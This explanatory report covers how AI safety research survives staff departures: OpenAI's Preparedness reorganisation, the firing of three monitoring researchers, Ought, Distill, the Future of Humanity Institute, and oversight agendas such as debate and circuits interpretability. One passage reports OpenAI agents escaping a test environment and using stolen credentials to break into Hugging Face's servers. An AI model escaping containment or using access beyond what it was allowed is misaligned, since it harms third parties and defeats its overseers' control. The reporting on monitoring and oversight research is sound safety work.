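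In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarized that report for The Next Web and added OpenAI's response on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called the head of safety.

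The two accounts largely match on how OpenAI had arranged the work. The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff on existing teams were now responsible for separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether people in this arrangement still form a team, which depends on details neither account gives, such as whether the subject leaders meet, share a budget and write a joint assessment.

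If everyone responsible for a catastrophic risk reports to Jain, as OpenAI's answer suggests, then one person sees all the risks, but the arrangement may depend heavily on Jain. A separate team could have had several members who understood how the risks fit together, while the leaders of individual subjects might each know only their own part.

### Robinson's resignation and the three dismissals

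These arrangements became a public issue after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breakout came weeks before the reported end of Preparedness, so dividing the team can't have caused it.

On October 3 The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that he led transparency work on the safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. A Chinese account of the resignation, 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), adds that he led the drafting of the company's current safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. He left about two months after OpenAI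 rearranged the staff who applied those rules.

Robinson criticized OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appeared. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities. He also thought that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants.

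The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. If he is right, another capable safety leader would not solve the problem, because they would face the same launch schedule.

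The Wall Street Journal first reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The researchers published an open letter on October 8, and OpenAI defended the firings the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company did not describe the information or say what each person had done with it.

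In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave three different explanations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said he was told he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of that job. The letter's signatories said OpenAI was still writing its policies for such investigations while this one was under way, and that he had tried to follow the policies as they stood.

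Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still check the systems' reasoning. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

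All three denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni went further than the letter, writing on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had repeatedly denied such allegations.

The public can't yet decide between these accounts. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who share its secrets, and to avoid revealing those secrets when it explains why. But OpenAI's general statement doesn't answer the researchers' specific ones. Achiam, who had left by then, similarly thought that safety researchers shouldn't be free to disclose every technical secret, but that the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a damaging decision.

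Unlike the people in the earlier cases, these researchers did not lead teams. This is also the only case in which OpenAI removed several people with closely related expertise at once. Korbak and Balesni both worked on chain-of-thought monitoring. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a position paper on the subject that involved researchers from across the industry, and two were among its lead authors. If only one had lost their job, another could have taken over at least some of the work.

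Other people at OpenAI can still study monitoring, and the letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as worrying publicly that monitorability is fragile and getting worse. Relationships with outsiders may be harder to replace. The dismissals didn't interrupt METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, because METR had already published its detailed report in late August. But a new contact would have to earn METR's trust before the next investigation.

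The remaining staff may also become more cautious. The three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but such caution is plausible even if OpenAI's decision was right. When a company dismisses people for breaking a rule and doesn't explain exactly what the rule forbids, others will probably avoid anything close to it. Some useful work with outside evaluators would then stop even though the people able to do it remained.

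### Separate teams or shared responsibility

OpenAI has preferred to spread safety work across the company rather than give it all to one unit. When it launched Superalignment, it said it expected many teams to contribute. After the team closed, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities." By August 2026, OpenAI was defending its arrangements for Preparedness by citing the strength of its research leaders in each subject.

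There is a good argument for doing safety work within the teams that train models. Researchers who train a model are likely to see its odd behavior first, and they can change the training when they find a fault. A separate safety team may learn about a problem late and then have to persuade someone else to fix it. Biologists may also assess biological risks better when they work beside the people developing the model's knowledge of biology.

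Spreading the work could also make it less dependent on a few people. Superalignment had one budget, two leaders and perhaps one effective sponsor. Once those people were gone, OpenAI could end the whole program with one decision, whereas ending safety research spread across a dozen projects would take many. Researchers on those projects also wouldn't need someone as senior as Sutskever to argue for chips.

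Recent events give OpenAI's side some support. The agents broke out while Preparedness still existed in its older form, so a dedicated team was not enough to prevent the failure. After the reorganization, OpenAI paused the training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that getting safety right was more important than any company's momentum. A company can evidently slow down for safety without a large separate unit. But OpenAI did so after a very public embarrassment, which doesn't show that it would slow down for a problem only its own staff knew about.

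The usual reply is that no single team now has the whole picture, as Constantin put it when reporting the division of Preparedness. Some dangers involve several subjects. After the attack on Hugging Face, a cybersecurity specialist might ask how skilled the agents were at breaking in, and an alignment specialist might ask why they did it at all. Somebody has to put the answers together and have enough time and authority to act on them.

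Long-range research also does badly when it competes with immediate needs. A safety researcher on a product team has a launch to prepare for and can always put off a question about systems several years away. Superalignment had people whose job was to keep asking such questions, but they didn't get the chips they wanted. A separate team therefore doesn't solve the problem if the company's leaders have other priorities.

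Glaese's responsibility for both research and safety also creates a conflict of interest, because an executive who wants research to go faster has to decide how much safety concerns should slow it down. A safety chief who reported directly to the chief executive or the board could more easily bring them a disagreement with Glaese. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee might provide another way to raise one. The structure of the teams matters less if those bodies have good information and can stop a launch.

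Gizmodo published a long list of safety leaders who left OpenAI, but the company was growing quickly (from 770 employees to about 1,700 in the year to October 2024) and had several safety leaders at any one time. The number of departures alone therefore doesn't settle the argument. A fair comparison would need to show that safety leaders left faster than leaders of OpenAI's other research teams.

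Figures for computing power and staff would be more useful, provided OpenAI defined safety research the same way before and after each reorganization. If the share going to long-range work held steady after the mergers, the critics would have much less reason for their main fear. The definition would have to be careful, because a company can easily count routine product testing as safety research once the work is spread across teams.

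Records of disagreements would be better still, because they would show how often safety staff asked to delay or change a launch, who heard the request and what that person decided. If such requests became rarer after July 2026 while outsiders kept finding serious problems, the staff had probably lost authority or an overall view of the risks. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if researchers on the product teams were finding faults earlier and getting them fixed before release. The safety reports that accompany launches could include some of this information and name whoever assessed the combined risks.

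Jain's departure would be another test of whether spreading the work has reduced the dependence on one person. The assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement risks would have to continue at the same standard, and someone else would have to be able to combine them.

Outsiders could check much of this if they had enough access. On September 12, 2026, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what OpenAI employees have. The three dismissed researchers fear that the company will use their case to limit that access. OpenAI told NPR that it has not abandoned the commitment.

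## Small groups: changes of aim, burnout and closure

When OpenAI closed a safety team, it usually moved the remaining researchers to other teams. A small group has no other teams, so its research may stop if its staff change their aim, burn out or lose their host institution. The nonprofit Ought changed its aim, the editors of the journal Distill burned out, and Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute.

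### Ought: from alignment experiments to a research tool

Ought studied factored cognition, which its *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks. Separate workers do these tasks without seeing the whole problem. For example, to find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, one worker might check whether a single paragraph mentions a placebo, while another checks whether the patients knew which group they were in.

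The idea is a form of scalable oversight. If people could judge each small step toward an AI system's answer, developers could supervise its reasoning as well as the answer.

Ought tested this mainly on people. In late 2018 it ran about 100 participant-hours of experiments, half of them in an app called Relay, where participants took turns working on a problem in a shared workspace. By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. It had also stopped asking participants to break down tasks and instead asked them to evaluate experts' work one piece at a time.

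For one of these experiments, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Participants who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they judged any step likely to be wrong, the method rejected the claim.

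Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When participants judged arguments with subclaims, the method classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly (69%). It was very cautious. It accepted only 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims.

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the scoring rule after seeing the data. That rule took almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and passed the step if the estimate was above 23%. Under another rule, which used the 25th percentile of the estimates and a threshold of 50%, accuracy fell to 59% and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Ought reported this itself and called the method brittle, mainly because participants disagreed so much about the same step.

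Some of the mistakes came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats," meaning that they were immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could see this, but the second expert had trouble finding a short quote that proved it.

Errors also accumulate as an argument gets longer. If judges get each step right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they get all five steps right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The open research group EleutherAI found a similar decline when it had the language model GPT-3 solve nested arithmetic problems in steps. Accuracy fell from 66% with one level of nesting to 17% with three. Working in steps still helped a great deal, since the model got only 15% and 2% right, respectively, when it answered directly.

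Ought had the money to continue these experiments. It had raised $3.8 million, including about $2.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $900,000 from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff explained why they had changed direction. They said that choosing a good task to test had been about as hard as designing the method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether factored cognition didn't work or they had picked the wrong task. They also doubted that their findings would apply to real uses.

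Ought therefore began building Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people find and review scientific papers. Because Elicit broke questions into steps, Ought could use it to try factored cognition on real tasks, and users reported wrong answers. By the time of the session, Ought had ten people, and about 10,000 researchers used Elicit each month.

The staff also saw the risk that they might learn nothing about alignment from the feature most useful to customers, and that the best way to improve the product might be to use a bigger model instead of splitting up the task. One of them expected good choices to be harder to make if Ought were a for-profit.

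Thirteen months later, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to the new company and that most of its staff had moved there. An independent board that included Christiano approved the sale, partly so that Elicit could raise money from investors. Elicit had raised $9 million, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

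Elicit then grew quickly, announcing in February 2025 that it had raised another $22 million and had more than 400,000 monthly users. It also said it would expand from academic research into decision-making for organizations. It still described its mission as increasing good reasoning, which was close to Ought's aim. But Elicit's success as a research assistant doesn't show whether factored cognition can keep a much more capable system under control, and Ought had been one of the few groups running experiments on that question.

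Ought's staff named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in factored cognition, so the idea didn't depend entirely on Ought's staff. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* asked whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition." o1 only partly resembles Ought's approach, because Ought wanted to avoid training all the steps together on the final result. Ought's original question also remains open. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most scalable oversight methods split up tasks, but nobody knows how much this makes the judgments in alignment research easier.

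Ought is poor evidence of key-person dependence. Most of its staff moved together to the new company, and no resignation forced the change. The experiments had given unclear results, and the staff found a project with better feedback and more money. A succession plan wouldn't have kept the experiments going unless Ought had also hired people who wanted to run them.

### Conjecture's less visible changes

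Conjecture, a for-profit company, has also changed how it presents its work, but its reasons are harder to establish. Its work on cognitive emulation is an attempt to build AI systems that reason in humanlike ways that people can follow. By the end of 2024, it was calling this work cognitive software and had also published *The Compendium*, a manifesto about AI.

Arb Research found no public output from Conjecture in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether Conjecture turned cognitive emulation into a product, dropped it or continued it privately. But Ought published enough about its experiments for outsiders to judge its change of direction.

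### Distill: when the editors burned out

Distill was an online machine learning journal known for its interactive diagrams and its articles on interpretability. Researchers volunteered as its editors on top of their normal jobs. By August 2018, a little over a year after its formal launch, it had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers.

Most researchers lacked the design skills to write a Distill article, so the editors helped them with diagrams, writing and structure. The editors wrote in their yearly update (Distill, 2018) that this could take 20 to 80 hours per article and had left them "severely over-capacity." They had also fallen behind on judging that year's Distill Prize, because some of the 59 entries were entire lecture series.

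The journal had too much work for its few editors, so they sensibly planned to do less individual mentoring and recruit more editors, which they hoped would make the journal more robust. They began by adding Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualization.

In July 2021 the editors of Distill announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely. They wrote that several volunteers had burned out and that reviews had become slow (Distill, 2021). They had reduced the mentoring, but every article still needed a lot of work.

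The editors blamed two features of the job. Their standards were impossible to meet in their spare time, which left them with a constant sense of falling short. Their goals also conflicted, since an editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article. Editors wrote some of Distill's best work, but critics saw this as a sign of corruption, so the journal avoided publishing several of their articles. Adding editors could reduce the hours each one worked, but they would all still face these conflicts.

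The editors stopped because of doubts about the journal as well as burnout. They had started Distill because they thought a journal would persuade universities and other institutions to take unusual formats seriously, but after four years they no longer believed this. Open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, and conservative ones hadn't changed their minds. This loss of confidence resembles MIRI's, though exhaustion may have made the editors more pessimistic.

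Distill's editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it because they wanted to preserve its "weird and idiosyncratic vision." They also worried that a weaker Distill would discourage other people from starting something better. The journal's dependence on its editors was therefore partly their choice. New editors might have kept it open by lowering its standards, which the old editors thought would be worse than closing it.

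When Distill closed, authors lost expert help that few others could offer and a neutral place to publish work by people from several institutions. The published articles remained, authors could still add to existing series, and anyone could use the journal's open-source template. Distill's editors also continued their own research, and some of them kept working on circuits inside neural networks elsewhere.

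The notice is valuable because the editors described their own burnout and explained its causes. It doesn't show how common burnout is among alignment leads. People who stop because they are exhausted have little reason to write about it at length, and some may give a more neutral explanation, such as wanting a change. Long hours alone don't prove that someone left because of burnout, since some people leave demanding jobs for other reasons.

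### A program that only one person could run

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, posted on LessWrong in December 2025, is about the Moonshot Alignment Program, which the group AI Plans ran to get participants to spend up to five weeks on the hardest parts of alignment. The program attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with doctorates, but only about 15 people took part.

In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organizer blames this mainly on a late and disorganized start. AI Plans had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and the organizer had expected technical colleagues to help write it. But reviewers also needed to communicate well, understand alignment research, be free for several hours a day and want to do the job, and only the organizer met all these requirements. A colleague built software to rank the applicants, but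 fixing it took several days, and doing the work by hand was faster. Writing the research guides was also much harder than expected, and the program began two weeks late.

The drop from 298 to 15 probably overstates the damage, because AI Plans would have rejected some applicants even if everything had gone well. Still, the organizer's explanation is plausible, and it describes a kind of key-person dependence that can cause problems even when nobody leaves. The group had people with technical knowledge, but only one person had the combination of skills and free time that the task required. A table that listed "technical knowledge" as a separate skill would not have shown the problem.

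The organizer called most of the mistakes fixable. Next time the group would promise feedback to only 50 applicants and allow at least three months for preparation. The organizer had also recruited more technical people and a well-organized teammate who might become a cofounder. A commenter suggested a simpler solution of starting on time and sending feedback to rejected applicants later or not at all. That would have removed much of the work that only the organizer could do.

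The organizer also described stress and anxiety, which eased after a move to CEEALAR, a residence where other alignment researchers were staying. The post doesn't describe burnout, and the organizer planned to try again.

### The Future of Humanity Institute: closure by the host

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had much more money and staff than Ought or Distill, but it belonged to Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with enough funding for three years. It became an early center for research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. It hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before most of today's alignment groups existed. Its staff peaked at about 40 just before the pandemic.

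The decline of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with a decision by its host faculty. According to FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, had worked at FHI since 2006. Open Philanthropy had promised £13.3 million in 2018, but much of it was never spent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and then stopped them.

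FHI's short contracts made a hiring freeze especially harmful. The institute usually employed researchers for two or three years, and Sandberg estimated that it offered extensions to perhaps 30%. An institute with 40 people on those terms would have about 12 left after three years without new hires, even if nobody resigned early. FHI didn't shrink exactly this way, because the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but the freeze was enough to empty much of the institute without any dismissals.

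Staff also found the administration exhausting. They coined a unit, "the Oxford," for the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. The institute's largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape such restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

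*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by Ough, gives more of the university's likely reasons. FHI had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff traveled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the official email system. The faculty once had to pay monthly charges because FHI had bought a SIM card for a guest and forgotten to cancel it. More fundamentally, the faculty valued papers in respected philosophy journals, while FHI valued new ideas that might improve the world and employed many people who weren't philosophers.

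Bostrom's management may have made matters worse. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom, praising his intellectual leadership but saying that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt hadn't sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

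The institute depended heavily on its administrators too. Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep it running. When she left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. Her departure left the institute with far less capacity to deal with the university, though Ough doesn't say that she burned out.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. The other staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but the university wouldn't discuss its future with them because that was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

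Late that year the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on April 16, 2024. FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. Oxford said that it regularly reviewed how to organize research, but didn't explain this decision. Bostrom reported that the university had told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

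FHI is a weaker example of dependence on a research lead than the public attention to Bostrom might suggest. The freeze came more than two years before his suspension, and he was back at work when the faculty decided not to renew the contracts. Researchers still wanted to work there, and a funder had already supplied the money. The university closed the institute through its control over hiring, which it would have had under any director.

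FHI more plausibly depended on Bostrom to maintain its standing with its host. Ough found that Bostrom spent little time on that relationship, and during his suspension nobody else could speak for the institute. Sandberg admitted that FHI had invested too little in university politics, had sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound, and had kept an informal structure after growing too large for it. The Global Priorities Institute, another young institute concerned with humanity's future, was still operating in the same faculty when FHI closed. It was more conventional, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the faculty's rules didn't make survival impossible.

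A different director, or an experienced manager working beside Bostrom, might therefore have saved FHI if they had started early enough. Staff discussed putting Bostrom in charge of research and having a chief executive run the rest. They also considered joining an Oxford college or the physics faculty, or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later said he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

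### Warning signs, handovers and what survived

| Group | Early warning | When the work stopped | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Brittle results, January 2020 | Ought sold Elicit and most staff left, September 2023 | Most of the team, the product and published experiments |
| Distill | Overworked editors, August 2018 | Hiatus, July 2021 | Articles and an open-source template |
| FHI | Hiring and fundraising freeze, 2020 | Closure, April 2024 | The Centre for the Governance of AI, published ideas and former staff working elsewhere |

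Each group had roughly three years or more between a public or obvious warning and its end, far longer than a normal notice period. Ought's experiments probably had less time than the table suggests, because its staff had switched to Elicit well before the sale. Even so, all three groups had enough time to train a successor.

Other things prevented a handover. Ought's staff preferred the new project, and Distill's editors didn't want anyone else to run the journal. FHI's researchers wanted their institute to continue, but they couldn't hire replacements or move it without outside approval.

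The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time. Distill's overwork looked like a staffing problem until the editors tried to fix it and found that the job itself was the cause. Ought's brittle results could have been a reason to run better experiments, as its researchers first proposed. FHI's freeze was a clearer danger because it stopped the institute from replacing people, whatever the quality of their work.

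FHI's governance team responded to that danger by leaving in 2021, while it still had enough people to form an independent organization. The researchers who stayed kept the Oxford name for three more years, but the institute had much less left to move by the time the university closed it.

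## Agendas that continued after their leads moved

Like FHI's governance work, four alignment efforts have continued after their leads changed jobs. Debate, circuits interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization took shape at OpenAI, and their leads have since left. The founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, left for the US government and came back about two years later. All four efforts survived, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agenda outlives a departure, but they do show what made it possible.

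### Debate and the problem of hidden flaws

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge, who knows less than either of them, decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One side wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei all worked at OpenAI at the time and later left.

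The judge doesn't need to follow the whole argument. Suppose one system writes a large change to a program, and a second system, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the critic disputes a step that uses an outside library, and the disagreement comes down to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code. If each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds reduce 1,024 steps to one.

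Debate works only if an honest critic can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Geoffrey Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she tested debate on people. Her participants argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes quickly found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, then got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where it went wrong. If the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a real mistake would point it out.

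Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. Prime numbers are a simple example. A computer can quickly tell that a very large number isn't prime without finding what divides it, and for large enough numbers nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, split the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges, and assert that no range contains a divisor. Both debaters know that some of these assertions are false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess, and will probably challenge a true one.

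*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoided the problem by making a debater write out its whole argument in a form a person could judge. In the programming example, the first system would have to document every piece of its code well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This is often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of the argument people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version another AI system can check is short.

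### The prover-estimator protocol

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) returned to step-by-step debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but changed the critic's job. The critic, which they call the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
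2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

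The prover gains if the estimator's next answers, or the person's judgment in the last round, show an error in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if the error is in the other direction. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest prover can make up its earlier losses when the argument reaches a human judge.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can say that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being it, which correctly implies that the original claim is false. The prover then has to pick a subclaim. It will probably pick a true one, and the estimator's 90% probability that this subclaim is true is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way again, the next error is at most about one point. A prover that can't find the flaw in its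 own argument therefore gains very little by hiding it.

The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some sound arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that small doubts can't overturn, a condition called stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a stable argument satisfies

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

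A small ρ means a sturdy argument. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. Even if the errors followed the worst possible pattern, a 5% chance of error in each study would create at most a 20% chance of losing the majority. But an argument with 20 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 20, so the same 5% could raise its chance of failing to 100%. The protocol rejects arguments like this even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones.

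The estimator also needs a lot of computing power to meet the guarantees. The amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The exponent is three times q, so each extra subclaim multiplies the factor by eight. The reward for honesty can also be tiny. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of argument, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, when the maximum is about 1.

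The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Because the proof was public, three academics at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin were able to find the error and fix it, and they became coauthors of the July 2026 revision.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the field still had no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He also said that current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours.

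### How debate survived Irving's moves

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. Work on debate continued at OpenAI for a while after he left. Barnes and Christiano ran the debate experiments with help from at least half a dozen people, and thanked Irving for comments on their drafts. Barnes was still a researcher at OpenAI in April 2021, when she gave an interview about debate on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Christiano had left earlier that year and founded ARC, where Barnes later built a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

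In December 2023, Irving agreed to join the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and he started the following April. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he expected to set aside technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take." AISI built an alignment team, and according to Irving's list of posts, its research agenda came out in May 2025 and the new debate protocol in June.

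An employer that hires a lead may want them to do other work. Irving spent much of his early time at AISI on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. By the end of his time there, about 80% of his technical advising was spread across the institute's other research.

Two coauthors, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, also continued the theoretical work. They worked on both new protocols and were still at Google DeepMind in 2026, two years after Irving started at AISI. Other researchers developed debate separately. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes his debate program as a fork of the 2018 proposal and later work by Irving, Barnes and others, and credits a collaborator at Anthropic with turning it into a coherent plan.

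The human experiments fared worse than the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that later experiments have mostly used language models as both debaters and judges. If models can't sustain an argument for more than a few turns, these experiments may never produce the long, confusing arguments that defeated Barnes's participants. Losing an experimenter who could quickly find and repair flaws may have set debate research back more than Irving's own moves did.

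More than four years passed between Barnes and Christiano's report and the prover-estimator protocol. The problem was hard, so job changes can't explain the whole delay. But Irving said he hadn't fully understood obfuscated arguments until a couple of years before the 2026 interview, which suggests the problem didn't get his full attention for much of that time.

### Circuits at OpenAI and Anthropic

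Circuits researchers try to explain a neural network as a collection of small mechanisms. The basic units are features, such as a detector for curved lines. A circuit is a group of connected features that together do a recognizable job. In an image-recognition network, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI found a circuit that combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a detector for cars.

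Olah left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and cofounded Anthropic with several former colleagues. Within about a year, his new team had published a mathematical account of circuits in small language models. Anthropic could support the work so quickly because its founders already believed in it.

The team published its main results of 2025 in two papers, *Circuit Tracing* by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. Arb Research lists both among Anthropic's safety work. The method replaces hard-to-read parts of a language model with features that people can interpret more easily. For a given prompt, the researchers then graph which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They check the graph by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as they expect from the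 graph.

For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the model answered "Austin." When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento," so it was using the intermediate step. They also found that the model chose possible rhyming words before writing a line of poetry. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs showed only part of what the model was doing.

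OpenAI kept studying interpretability after Olah left, with different people and partly different methods. In 2023 its researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2, and in 2024 they trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Arb Research still listed an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2025. Several of Olah's collaborators also left OpenAI, and the field ended up with two large interpretability groups.

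Olah, who founded the circuits work, still led interpretability at Anthropic in 2025, so the work hasn't had to continue without him. It may depend on him less than it did at OpenAI. Other researchers led the 2025 papers, and Michael Hanna and colleagues released open-source tools for tracing circuits. Outsiders can use these tools on models with public weights, but they can't repeat the experiments on Claude without Anthropic's help.

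### Weak-to-strong generalization after Superalignment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Superalignment team had a weak AI model supervise a strong one, to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then used it to label new examples. They trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and tested whether it became more accurate than the small model. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

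The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

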